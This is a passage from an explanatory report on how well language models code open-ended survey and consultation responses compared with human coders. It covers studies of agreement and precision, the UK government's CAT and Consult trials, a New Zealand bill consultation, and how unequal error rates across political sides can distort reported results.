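Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, in this case 4,048 answers that people had coded. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on the other 1,024 answers.

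Ambiguity can't explain most of these errors, because the two human coders usually agreed. The models' F1 scores were around 0.9 for concrete reasons such as money, interest and fun, but only 0.02 to 0.3 for "no reason", "other" and "other survey characteristics". The human coders put answers such as "don't know" and "xxx" under "no reason". GPT-4o returned no category for more than 60 percent of the answers that belonged there, apparently because it treated them as blank.

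A clearer instruction might have fixed some of this, and fine-tuning fixed much of it. But without fine-tuning, even GPT-4o did worse than an older, simpler machine-learning method trained on 5,000 human-coded answers from the same survey. The older method had a median F1 of 0.83 across the categories, compared with 0.72 for the best model given only a prompt and 0.88 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. An organization that already has thousands of coded answers therefore has little reason to rely on a prompt alone.

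Hudde and Taflinger obtained better results with newer models and a more political question. They asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or wouldn't date someone from the other party. They drew up 15 codes by reading the answers, then agreed on the codes for every answer through discussion. They coded one respondent's wish not to get caught in the "crossfire of politics" as "unwilling: conflict". Two master's students and eight models then coded all the answers using the same two pages of instructions.

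The two students agreed with the researchers' codes at kappas of 0.65 and 0.66, and with each other at 0.60. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 with the researchers' codes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.71, and GPT-5.2 also did significantly better than the students. Cheaper models such as GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4 did considerably worse. Adding 200 hand-coded answers to the prompt helped every model except GPT-5 nano, mostly on answers the human coders had disagreed on. None of the three best models did much worse than both students on any single code, so none had failed to learn a particular category.

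This is some of the most relevant evidence for politically divided text, because the answers are real, short, and about partisan feeling. A kappa of 0.72 still supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. It also measures agreement with the two researchers who wrote the codebook, and another team might have defined the categories differently. Hudde and Taflinger show that the best models learned the researchers' distinctions from two pages of instructions better than the students did.

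### Models that give out too many codes

Problems are easier to miss when a response can have several codes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Coding*, Soria (2026) tested 21 models on four survey questions, using sociologists' codes as the reference. All the models assigned too many categories, and precision was 40 to 50 percentage points below recall.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 respondents worry about cost. A model finds 90 of them, for a recall of 90 percent, but its precision is only 45 percent. It must have given the code to 200 people, so a report based on its codes would double the number who worry about cost. In general,

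$$\frac{\text{number reported}}{\text{true number}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

This problem can't affect the codebook as a whole when every response gets exactly one code, because each wrong code is a false positive for one category and a false negative for another. Precision and recall are therefore equal once all the categories are pooled. The German study allowed only one code per response, and in the dating study only 5.7 percent of responses had more than one. Soria's package, CatLLM, lets models assign several categories by default.

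The guide to CatLLM advertises 98 percent accuracy compared with human consensus, which can occur alongside such low precision when a code is rare. If 2 of 100 people hold a view and the model finds both but wrongly includes 2 others, its accuracy is 98 percent and its precision is 50 percent.

Soria's remedies are longer definitions with explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, an "Other" category for answers that fit nowhere else, and a requirement that several models agree unanimously before a code counts. Groups of inexpensive downloadable models did better this way than the best single commercial model. But because a unanimity rule can only remove codes, it will tend to improve precision and lower recall, and the codes it removes may include those for answers that express a minority position in unusual words.

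### Models that don't follow the codebook

A model may also apply the everyday meaning of a category instead of the codebook's definition. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, leaves out labor strikes, while another widely used scheme counts them. A model that relies on the everyday meaning may code strikes the same way whichever definition it receives.

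One study tested four downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on codebooks with 8, 12 and 142 categories. The tests that need no human codes check whether a model returns only valid labels, matches each definition to its label, codes the codebook's own examples correctly, and gives the same answers when the categories are reordered. The models nearly always returned valid labels but had trouble following the codebooks. Further training on human-coded examples improved their performance by up to 55 percent.

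Later models seem to have overcome part of the problem. Nakamura and colleagues repeated the 12-category task on violence in Pakistan with 100 event summaries. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original codes, while the three doctoral students averaged 0.46. The codes have been public for years, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. The models only roughly matched human coders on two other published codebooks. In one, coders sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither. The six original coders averaged 0.45 with one another, and the same two models reached about 0.44 with them. In the other, on nostalgic language, the original coders averaged 0.56 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.54.

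A stronger model can't make up for a missing definition. Halterman and Keith argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that language models make it tempting for researchers to skip writing one. Human coders would ask what a vague category is supposed to cover, but a model can return codes without that information. For example, a person might ask how to code a comment that each county should decide for itself, while a model would probably just return "support" or "oppose".

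### Why the results differ so much

How closely a model matches human coders depends a good deal on its age and size. Hudde and Taflinger found that within each company's range, more advanced models came closer to the researchers' codes. The small Llama 3.2 model that performed worst in the German study also matched only 4 percent of the reference codes on the hardest sarcastic posts in Haman's test. Past a certain level, the choice of model matters less. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent medium-sized and large models, including downloadable ones, performed similarly. An agency that can't send comments to an outside company may therefore lose little by running a model on its own computers.

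The early studies used models that are now several generations old. According to Haman, Gilardi and colleagues (2023) reported that ChatGPT coded texts for stance, relevance, topic and frame better than crowd workers, at about one-thirtieth of the cost. But crowd workers did poorly in the 2026 comparison, so they were an easy standard to beat. Rytting and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 code 7,500 descriptions that Americans gave of Republicans and Democrats into two or three categories. According to von der Heyde and colleagues, GPT-3 agreed with the human coders about as poorly as they agreed with one another. Mellon and colleagues (2024) had models sort Britons' answers about the most important issue facing the country into about 50 categories. Claude models came closest to a trained human coder, followed by GPT-4, and Llama did much worse.

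The British result shows that a long codebook isn't always hard to apply. A response such as "the NHS" or "immigration" is nearly the same as the name of its category, so 50 categories of this kind may be easier to apply than a single one such as "emotive rhetoric". *An Empirical Investigation into the Utility of Large Language Models* reports 97 percent accuracy for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on straightforward survey questions, and 88 to 91 percent on questions that needed more interpretation. Soria, in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, also found that models approached human reliability only on the simpler tasks.

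Language may have contributed to the weak German results, but the study can't separate it from the other causes. GPT-4o's German was good enough to code the concrete reasons almost perfectly. It did worst on answers such as "xxx", which aren't in any language, because it either didn't have or didn't apply a rule about non-answers.

The best model can also change with the subject. *Experiences in Using LLMs to Code Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Bruns, 2025) reports on a conference talk about some 31,000 survey answers on climate change, gender-inclusive language, trans rights and the war in Ukraine. Models rated each answer on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. With a general prompt, GPT-5-mini came closest to the human codes across the four topics, but Mistral and Gemini models did better on climate change and when the prompt had issue-specific instructions. A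 team that tests a model on one controversy therefore can't assume it will do equally well on another.

Some low scores may reflect errors in the reference codes more than errors by the models. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu had 15 models recode the texts of 14 published studies. Reading notes on their work, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, report alphas of only 0.12 to 0.41 between the models' codes and the original ones. Some of the original codes came from older machine classifiers, which also make errors.

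### Whether human codes should remain the standard

Some researchers now argue that human codes should no longer be the gold standard against which other coders are tested. Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer attentive human coders to recent models on quality alone, since the two agree about equally well and struggle with the same texts. *AI and Research Methods*, a survey of how political scientists use language models, similarly argues that human-coded standards become "less secure" as models match or exceed people on some tasks. Researchers then have to pay more attention to validity.

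Researchers can test how well models code text without treating human codes as correct. Benoit et al. (2025) had models estimate the policy positions in parties' coalition agreements. The estimates fit standard theories of how governments form better than hand-coded ones did, which counts in the models' favor, provided the theories are right. Hansen (2026) proposes checking whether a model can reconstruct a passage from its codes with the meaning intact. Codes that pass this test capture something real about the text, but it may not be what the researcher wanted to know. For example, codes for tone and topic could let a model reconstruct a comment on a gun law quite well and still leave out whether the writer supports the law.

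*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) objects that many of the studies used to support replacing human coders relied on public datasets. A model may have seen these datasets in training, including the codes, and would then do worse on new material. This objection applies less to the main results of Nakamura and colleagues and of Hudde and Taflinger, who compared the models with codes that their own teams had produced. Von der Heyde and colleagues are cautious for a different reason. They acknowledge that human coders are subjective, but argue that the gap between models and human coders in their study was so large that the models must have been making systematic mistakes.

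Both sides have a point, because coding involves both deciding what a category means and applying it to each response. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the best models can apply categories about as well as a careful person with the same instructions, at least on the tasks in these studies, but it gives no reason to let models decide what the categories mean.

Two coders with the same reliability can also distort the results by different amounts. If ten people split the work, their misreadings will partly cancel out, unless they all have the same blind spot. A single model that takes a certain joke literally will probably do so every time the joke appears.

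Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models code the texts, having people review the ones on which the models disagree, and giving a range in the final report where ambiguity remains. This makes good use of people's time, but it can't catch mistakes the models share, such as taking a sarcastic post for praise, as most models did in Haman's test. People therefore also need to code some of the texts on which every model agrees, before seeing the models' answers.

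## How models build lists of themes, and what government trials found

Most of the tests in the previous section gave the model a finished codebook. A new consultation usually has none, so somebody has to draw up the categories from the responses. This step, called theme generation, matters most for minority positions. If the list has no theme for a view, officials can't count the people who hold it, however accurate the later coding is.

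Suppose that 20 of the 330 opponents of the invented gun law object only to a clause that exempts retired police officers. If that objection had its own theme, an official would see that a small amendment could satisfy 2 percent of the commenters. Otherwise, the 20 comments would probably be coded as "opposes the law" or "other concerns", and the official might never hear about the objection.

### How a model draws up the list

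The UK's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year. Together with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, it built a Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) that runs on Google's Gemini models. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains how the tool works:

1. A program sends the model some background on the consultation, the question that people answered, and a batch of responses, and asks for the themes in that batch.
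2. The program does this for every batch, then shuffles all the responses and starts again. The repeated passes produce many duplicates, but also a more varied set of themes.
3. Further requests to the model merge similar themes into a single list, in which every theme has a title and a description.
4. Officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list. They can remove, reword, merge, split or add themes.
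5. For theme mapping, several models compare each response with the corrected list. The response gets a theme if most of them agree that it belongs there.

A rare view can appear in the early lists and still disappear when the model merges them. If each batch held 50 gun comments, the average batch would contain one about retired police officers. The model might list it as "objects to the police exemption", then merge it into "thinks the law is unfair" along with many other complaints. How broad a theme should be is a matter of judgment, and people differ on it too. When the department tested CAT on old consultations, it found that people had used themes as general as "Benefits (general)" where the tool had named the individual benefits.

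Two features of CAT could protect rare views. It keeps a separate list of "golden insights", points that only a few respondents make but that could matter for policy. It can also draw up separate lists for different groups, such as people who ticked "agree" and those who ticked "disagree". On a divided subject, this helps the smaller side. The objection about retired police officers appears in 2 percent of all the gun comments but 6 percent of the opponents' comments, so it is less likely to look negligible in a list made from opponents' comments alone.

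### What a human check can catch

Officials can only add a missing theme if they come across it. If a share $p$ of respondents hold a view and a reviewer reads $n$ responses drawn at random from a large collection, the chance that none of them expresses the view is

$$P(\text{absent}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Share of respondents who hold the view | Chance that 100 random responses contain no example | Responses needed for a 95% chance of at least one example |
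|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 598 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a reviewer who sees a view only once may take it for an oddity. A view that 2 percent of people hold has a 40 percent chance of appearing at most once in 100 responses. If there are five such views, each held by different people, the sample has only about a one in two chance of including all five.

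The Department for Transport gives its staff a calculator that estimates how many responses they should read. In its worked example, the calculator recommends reading 120 of 5,000 responses to a question with 15 themes, each mentioned in at least 5 percent of responses. A sample of that size would miss a view expressed in 2 percent of responses about 9 percent of the time, and one expressed in 1 percent about 30 percent of the time. The 5 percent minimum comes from advice by Savanta, a market research company, and the department acknowledges that the results are sensitive to it. Staff are supposed to keep reading if they find themes that the tool missed, but if a rare view doesn't appear in the sample, they may have no reason to continue.

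People who write codebooks by hand have the same problem. The department's guidance recommends drafting a codebook from 100 to 200 responses, whereas CAT processes every response. A model's list could therefore cover minority positions better than a traditional one, if the model recognizes rare views and doesn't merge them into other themes. The human check guards well against missing a common theme but poorly against missing a rare one.

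### How many themes CAT found

A list of themes is harder to score than a set of codes because there is no single correct list. The department found no study that compared codebooks written by separate human teams from the same data. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, argue that comparing a list with one "true" version defeats the purpose of looking for new ideas. They merge the lists from several people and models, then measure how much of the merged list each coder found and how many ideas only that coder had.

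They tried the method on 127 messages between teachers and the designers of a physics program. A model told to produce too many codes found more of the merged list. This is an easy way to score well, but it leaves someone with a very long list to read. A model given an unrelated conversation found much less of the merged list. The method can therefore identify a list that has little to do with the responses, but not which of two sensible lists an official should use.

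The Department for Transport treated human lists of themes as correct. It began by comparing lists that people and CAT had made independently. For 11 questions with about 9,100 responses, people had identified 165 themes. CAT found 124 of them, a recall of 75 percent, with a range of 57 to 85 percent on individual questions. Its precision was 50 percent, so half of its themes matched nothing on the human lists. Some of those may be real themes that people missed or thought unimportant, and others may be inventions, but the department didn't separate the two.

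The count of 124 is an estimate because the team used a language model to judge whether each of CAT's themes meant the same as a human one. That model had a macro F1 of 0.8 on labeled examples. The department also didn't separate rare themes from common ones in the comparison, so it's unclear whether the 41 missing themes were mostly minority positions.

CAT did better when officials used it on real consultations. They started from its list of themes, read some responses and corrected the list. CAT's original list contained 90 percent of the 480 main themes they ended up with. But a missing theme was counted only if an official noticed it. In two of the four projects, officials added no main themes, so CAT's recall was 100 percent. One was a call for evidence on ports with about 34 responses per question, and officials read all of them. The other was a consultation on driving tests with about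 25,600 responses per question, and officials read a sample. The 100 percent score is therefore much stronger evidence of a complete list for the ports than for the driving tests.

Missing themes also make every later step less accurate. According to the department, Francis et al. (2024) had models write their own themes and code responses with them, then compared the results with human coding based on human themes. The best F1 was 0.45. If CAT finds 75 percent of the themes and 90 percent of the mentions of those themes, it will find about 68 percent of all mentions, assuming that the missing themes are mentioned as often as the rest. Having people correct the list should raise that figure, mostly for common themes.

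### Blind and non-blind results for theme mapping

The department ran two similar tests of theme mapping. In the blind one, people had coded the responses without seeing CAT's codes. In the non-blind one, social researchers looked at CAT's codes and changed any they disagreed with.

| | Blind | Researchers corrected CAT's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
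| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Average F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Anchoring could produce this gap. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, so a researcher may keep a defensible theme that they would not have assigned themselves. CAT assigned more themes than people did in the blind test, as the models in Soria's study did, but this excess almost disappeared in the non-blind test.

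But the two tests also used different texts. Most of the blind responses came from paid online workers who answered questions written for research, and other paid workers did much of the coding. The non-blind responses came from the driving test consultation and from a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine. CAT had drafted the themes used in the non-blind test, which may have made them easier for it to apply. The department also upgraded the models before some of the live projects. Anchoring is therefore one explanation among several, and the totals can't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

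The evaluation's annexes suggest that reviewing existing codes, rather than coding separately, accounts for part of the high agreement. The blind test included three questions from a call for ideas on transport. For one of them, two researchers coded 50 responses separately and reached a kappa of 0.77. For the other two, each researcher coded one question and then reviewed 10 percent of the other's work, and their kappa was 0.99. No model took part in this coding. The reviewed questions were probably easier, since CAT's blind kappas on them were 0.83 and 0.90, compared with 0.60 on the first. But 0.99 is still remarkably high for this kind of work, most likely because the researchers were reviewing each other's codes.

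The Kharkiv survey supports the same conclusion. Two people agreed on its responses at a kappa of 0.75, close to the 0.77 for the transport question, so the two sets may have been about equally hard to code. Yet CAT's kappa with a person was 0.92 on the Kharkiv responses, where researchers had corrected its codes, and 0.60 on the transport question, where they hadn't seen its codes. Each comparison rests on 50 responses, so this evidence is only suggestive.

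The department concludes that CAT generally agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. This is true for the eight questions that paid workers coded, but both levels of agreement were low. CAT's kappas with individual workers ranged from 0.37 to 0.56, and the workers' kappas with one another ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The blind kappa of 0.71 is higher mainly because on these questions the department compared CAT with the majority vote of three workers, which removes many individual mistakes. On the transport question, where two departmental researchers worked separately, the researchers agreed with each other clearly more than with CAT.

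CAT also gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of responses that mention each theme. The program calculates it by redrawing the responses at random 1,000 times, which shows how much the share might vary with a different set of respondents. The interval doesn't account for coding errors. If 2 percent of 25,600 responses received a theme, it would run from about 1.8 to 2.2 percent, even if the tool had missed half of the people who mentioned that theme. The department had hoped to use the probabilities that the models attach to their own answers to flag possible errors, but the models gave nearly every answer a probability close to 100 percent, including answers that human reviewers thought were wrong.

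### The Consult trial on disability benefits

The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built Consult, the GPT-4o tool mentioned earlier, which follows broadly the same steps as CAT. The team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), published in August, covers a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on reforming health and disability benefits. It is the largest of the government trials, with 125 reviewers checking 87,738 responses.

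Consult agreed with a reviewer more closely than two reviewers agreed with each other, with an average F1 of 0.816 compared with 0.710. Reviewers left all of Consult's themes unchanged for 73 percent of responses, while two reviewers gave identical themes for 65 percent. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

This result is much less impressive than it sounds because the reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked on the screen and could change them, instead of coding responses from scratch. This was also true in the part of the trial that measured how well two reviewers agreed. When people edit the same draft, their versions usually end up closer to the draft than to one another. If two reviewers check the same 100 coded responses and each changes a different 20, each agrees with the tool on 80 responses, but they agree with each other on only 60.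 The tool then appears to beat the human benchmark, even though every change may have been a matter of taste.

The result is still somewhat informative. If Consult had made many obvious mistakes, the two reviewers should have corrected them in the same way. If both had made the same 20 changes in the example, they would have agreed with each other on all 100 responses and with the tool on 80. That pattern didn't appear, so either Consult made few obvious mistakes or the reviewers often left them uncorrected. The reviewers typically spent 19 seconds on a response. But in the second part of the trial they added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so they weren't simply accepting the tool's choices.

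The two F1 scores also come from different phases. The score of 0.710 is from the first phase, when two reviewers checked 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions, and the score of 0.816 is from the second, when one reviewer checked up to 5,000 responses per question. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases. If that made the themes clearer, two reviewers would probably also have agreed with each other more often in the second phase, but nobody measured this agreement.

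Results from a campaign show how much can change from one phase to the next. A campaign website had collected answers to three of its own questions, including one about the effect of losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The Incubator tested Consult on these answers in the same two phases:

| Campaign responses | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and a reviewer, F1 | about 0.46 and 0.42 | about 0.86 |
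| Two reviewers, F1 | about 0.48 | not measured |

In the first phase, Consult did slightly worse than a second reviewer. Comparing its second-phase score with the reviewers' first-phase score would make it look almost twice as good as they were, and the headline comparison for the main consultation combines phases in this way. The Incubator calls the campaign results encouraging but doesn't explain why Consult's score rose from about 0.44 to 0.86 on answers from the same campaign. The rise is too large to put down to chance and probably reflects revised themes or a different way of reviewing.

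The Incubator also checked whether the reviewers' changes affected the order of the themes, since officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. On average, a theme moved by half a place. But this check left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of the responses to its question. The exclusion is technically reasonable because a few changes can move a small theme several places, but it means the check doesn't cover minority positions. In the gun example, it would leave out the objection about retired police officers.

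Reviewers could mark a response as "None of the above" if it made a substantive point that no theme covered. They did so for 4.5 percent of responses, and the Incubator reasonably infers that the list had missed no common theme. But 4.5 percent is about 3,200 of the 70,738 responses in the second phase, and nearly the same share as the 50 comments that favor local control in the gun example. Those responses could contain one sizable minority position or dozens of unrelated points. The figure also leaves out any rare views that reviewers placed under a broader theme.

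After the consultation closed, one reviewer checked 200 more responses per question to see whether themes drawn from early responses still suited the later ones. Consult's F1 was 0.849. This suggests that the themes still suited late responses, although the reviewer again started from Consult's codes.

### The water and cosmetic procedures trials

Consult also sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking it.

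The same press release reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. The comparison favors Consult, because it had two chances to match a group and the groups had only one chance to match each other. A separate summary by the Incubator for AI gives fairer figures, reporting that reviewers made no changes to Consult's themes for 64 to 69 percent of responses.

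These numbers also give a rough estimate of the errors that both groups noticed. If Consult matched one group on 64 percent of responses, the other on 69 percent, and at least one on 83 percent, it matched both on about 64 + 69 − 83 = 50 percent. The two groups agreed with each other on 55 percent. So on about 5 percent of responses, both groups chose the same answer and Consult chose a different one. Those Consult answers are the most likely to be clear mistakes, apart from any that both groups overlooked.

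The Scottish trial came first and is more informative about theme generation. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool, Consult, on about 2,000 responses to a consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as injections. Its F1 was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing for 60 percent of the answers they checked. But they marked 14 percent of the answers as "Other", usually because no theme on the list fitted. They used this label 793 times, compared with 47 times for Consult.

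In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given". Consult had recorded these people as giving no reason when they had given one that wasn't on the list. For someone with an unusual view, this is worse than being put in a vague category, because an official has no reason to look at the answer again.

Some of the "Other" labels were mistakes or a way to record general hostility, but many marked answers whose themes were missing from the list. The reviewers went back to those answers and found that Consult's original long list had covered most of them. Those themes were lost when the tool condensed the list and officials edited it. The reviewers said they should have trusted the first list more and changed it less. Shortening the list, which officials help to do, can therefore do more damage to minority positions than the model's reading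 of the responses.

Makinson and colleagues say the reviewers' changes had a negligible effect on the theme rankings. In their example question, however, the reviewers cut the most common theme from 318 responses to 250 and raised the second from 277 to 329. No theme moved by more than one place, but a different theme came first, so an official reporting the most common concern would have named a different one after the review.

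In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response by hand. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reported that in September 2026 the team was still testing Consult and could not take on new consultations. CAT's evaluation appears to be the latest the government has published for either tool.

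### Tests outside government

The government trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on 903 answers from a survey of PhD students in Europe. Five people each read the answers to one or two of six questions, wrote short codes for them, and grouped the codes into themes. GPT-5.4 did the same job without seeing their work.

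Because the people and the model chose their own names for everything, kappa wouldn't work. Bergmann and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which ignores names and looks at pairs of answers. For each pair, it asks whether both coders put the two answers together or both kept them apart. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which they agree in this sense and $R_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

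$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - R_e}{1 - R_e}$$

As with kappa, 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, but scores varied widely between questions. For codes, the score was 0.35 on how to improve students' finances and 0.85 on whether respondents had anything else to add.

Bergmann and colleagues note that these averages are close to the 0.68 "within humans". That figure compares each person's codes with the same person's themes, so it measures how much the groupings changed when one coder moved from narrow categories to broader ones, not intercoder reliability. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show whether a second person would have matched the first more closely than GPT-5.4 did. The coders looked at the model's results afterward and said that these reflected their own categories. The study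 suggests that a recent model can produce a sensible grouping unaided, and that the broader themes vary more than the narrow codes.

The American polling firm Langer Research had a much worse experience. *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* describes how the firm asked Claude Opus 4 in the summer of 2025 to code 1,166 answers about what was going well in Texas public schools. The firm's analysts had used 45 categories. Claude created 21, combining parents' involvement in schools with that of the wider community.

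Langer Research checked the first 500 answers and found acceptable codes for 42 percent of them. Another 35 percent were substantive answers that had a clearly wrong code or no code. The remaining 23 percent were blank or expressed no opinion, and the model had left them uncoded. The results weren't much better when Claude received the analysts' 45 categories. For 71 percent of the answers, at least one code differed from the human codes.

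Some errors turned criticism into praise, which matters for political text. One person praised schools for doing well "despite lack of funding or support by the Governor", and the model counted this as saying that funding was going well. Another wrote that Texas public schools were declining, which the model coded as a positive attitude. Other errors were stranger. Claude coded the answer "sports" as "food and nourishment", and "access to meals" as sports. A model that can hold a conversation can distinguish sports from food, so these errors look more like marks in the wrong columns of a spreadsheet than failures to understand the answers.

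The way the firm ran the test makes that plausible. It gave Claude the whole spreadsheet through the ordinary chat website, with category names but no definitions, and asked for a completed spreadsheet. By contrast, von der Heyde and colleagues sent answers one at a time, and Hudde and Taflinger gave the later Claude Opus 4.5 two pages of instructions. Langer Research acknowledges most of these limits. Its pilot is poor evidence of what the best models can do, though it is a good guide to what an organization may get if it uploads a file and accepts what comes back.

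### What the equality checks covered

Both government teams checked whether their tools worked less well for some groups. For the disability benefits consultation, the Incubator compared respondents who did and didn't report a disability or health condition. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for those who did and 0.815 for those who didn't. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4 percent of responses in both groups, which is some evidence that the list of themes fit both groups' responses equally well. The rate was 5.8 percent for people who preferred not to say.

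The Department for Transport tested whether CAT's F1 varied with respondents' age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or whether English was their main language, using 3,612 answers from paid online workers. It found no practically important differences. The largest, just under 3 percentage points, favored Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents over white ones. Too few people aged 70 or over, or without formal qualifications, took part for the team to analyze them separately. The test used themes written by people, so it can't show whether CAT's own lists leave out some groups' concerns.

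Neither team tested whether accuracy differed by political views. Their results don't answer that question indirectly, because disabled and non-disabled people are on both sides of most arguments. A tool could be equally accurate for both groups and still make more mistakes with opponents of a policy than with supporters.

### A contested bill in New Zealand

Such mistakes could matter in a case like New Zealand's proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, which would set principles for good lawmaking and create a board to apply them. The Ministry for Regulation's *Information Release Summary of Submissions for proposed Regulatory Standards Bill* reports that about 23,000 submissions arrived between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 20,108 (about 88 percent) opposed the bill and 76 (0.33 percent) supported it fully or partly. Nearly 12 percent took no clear position, according to Newstalk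 ZB's *David Seymour's regulation legislation proposal gets tiny 0.3% support*.

The ministry had hired a specialist consultancy, Public Voice, to help count support and opposition. In reply to an information request about the use of language models, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) listed the consultancy's safeguards, including that no more than three people had access to the submissions and that the text was not used to train other models. In another reply, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) denied that it had disregarded most submissions and said that staff or the consultancy had analyzed all of them.

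No realistic rate of coding errors could overturn a majority of 88 percent. Some submissions also followed templates, and the Ministry for Regulation (2025) released one that opens by opposing the bill, which would be hard to misread. Small error rates could distort the count of supporters far more. Miscoding just 1 percent of opponents as supporters would have added about 200 people to a group of 76. If 3 percent of the roughly 2,800 submissions without a clear position actually favored the bill, true support would be more than double the reported figure.

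A person could read all 76 submissions coded as supporting in an afternoon and remove any that didn't belong. Finding supporters the coding had missed would take longer, because someone would have to read a sample from the other two groups.

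## Whether coding errors fall more heavily on one political side

Even when error rates are equal on both sides, coding can badly distort a small group's total, as it could have for the 76 supporters of the New Zealand bill. If a model's error rate is higher for one side, it can also make two groups that said the same things appear to disagree.

### How unequal errors create a gap

Suppose a survey asks Democrats and Republicans about a gun law, and a researcher wants to know how many people in each party worry about how the police would enforce it. For one party, let $p$ be the true share of responses that voice this concern and $R$ the model's recall on those responses. Let $F$ be the false-positive rate, which is the share of responses without the concern that the model wrongly codes as having it. The share that the researcher measures is

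$$m = Rp + F(1 - p)$$

where $Rp$ covers the responses that the model correctly finds and $F(1-p)$ covers those it adds by mistake.

Suppose 30 percent of each party voice the concern about enforcement and the model never codes it where it is absent, but its recall is 0.90 for Democrats and 0.70 for Republicans. The measured shares would be 0.90 × 30 = 27 percent of Democrats and 0.70 × 30 = 21 percent of Republicans. A reader would conclude that Democrats worry more about enforcement, although the coding produced the whole six-point gap. Uneven recall can also hide a real difference. If nearly 39 percent of Republicans voiced the concern and Democrats stayed at 30 percent, the measured share would be 27 percent for both parties.

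False positives matter more when a concern is rare. Nearly all responses lack the concern, so even a small difference between the parties in how often the model wrongly adds it has a large effect on the measured shares. Suppose 5 percent of each party voice the concern and recall is 0.90 for both. If the false-positive rate is 2 percent for Democrats and 6 percent for Republicans, the measured shares are 6.4 percent for Democrats and 10.2 percent for Republicans.

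Equal error rates don't create a gap, but they do shrink a real one. If $R$ and $F$ are the same for both parties, then

$$m_1 - m_2 = (R - F)(p_1 - p_2)$$

With a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 15. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates, but applying the same correction to everyone won't remove partisan skew.

A correct total does not prove that the coding was accurate, either. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small downloadable models on Twitter posts. One, Zephyr, coded 43.0 percent of 500 posts as hate speech, exactly the true share. But it missed 31.6 percent of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others, and the two errors canceled out. If one party had written most of the missed posts and the other most of the wrongly flagged ones, the total would still have been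 right, but both parties' figures would have been wrong.

### Political opinions and coding errors

"Political bias" can refer to three things: which side a model favors when asked political questions, whether it codes text from both sides equally accurately, and whether it changes its code for a text when someone adds a party's name. Only comparing accuracy between the two sides directly measures partisan skew in coding errors, but much of the research is about the opinions models express.

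Many models lean to the left when they express their own views. *IssueBench* (2025), a study of how models write about political issues, compared their slant with the positions of American voters on 20 issues and found that every model tested leaned toward the Democrats. That doesn't show that the same models would miscode Republicans' comments. A person who wants strict gun laws can easily see that "shall not be infringed" expresses opposition to them, and a left-leaning model may too. A model's leaning is more likely to affect its coding when a comment is ambiguous, or when the code requires a contested judgment, such as whether a comment is hateful.

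Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured both opinions and coding. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. They tested 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format and other settings. Most models' average scores fell on the libertarian left, but the results varied considerably with these settings. The smallest models scored near the center, possibly because they were hardly responding to the statements.

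The researchers then gave the models political roles and had them code hate speech and people's sentiment toward various topics. For hate speech, the role mattered less than the model's size and the group under attack. Sentiment codes agreed best with the reference codes when the model had no political role or a centrist one. Debevc and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the political compass doesn't translate simply into a particular coding bias.

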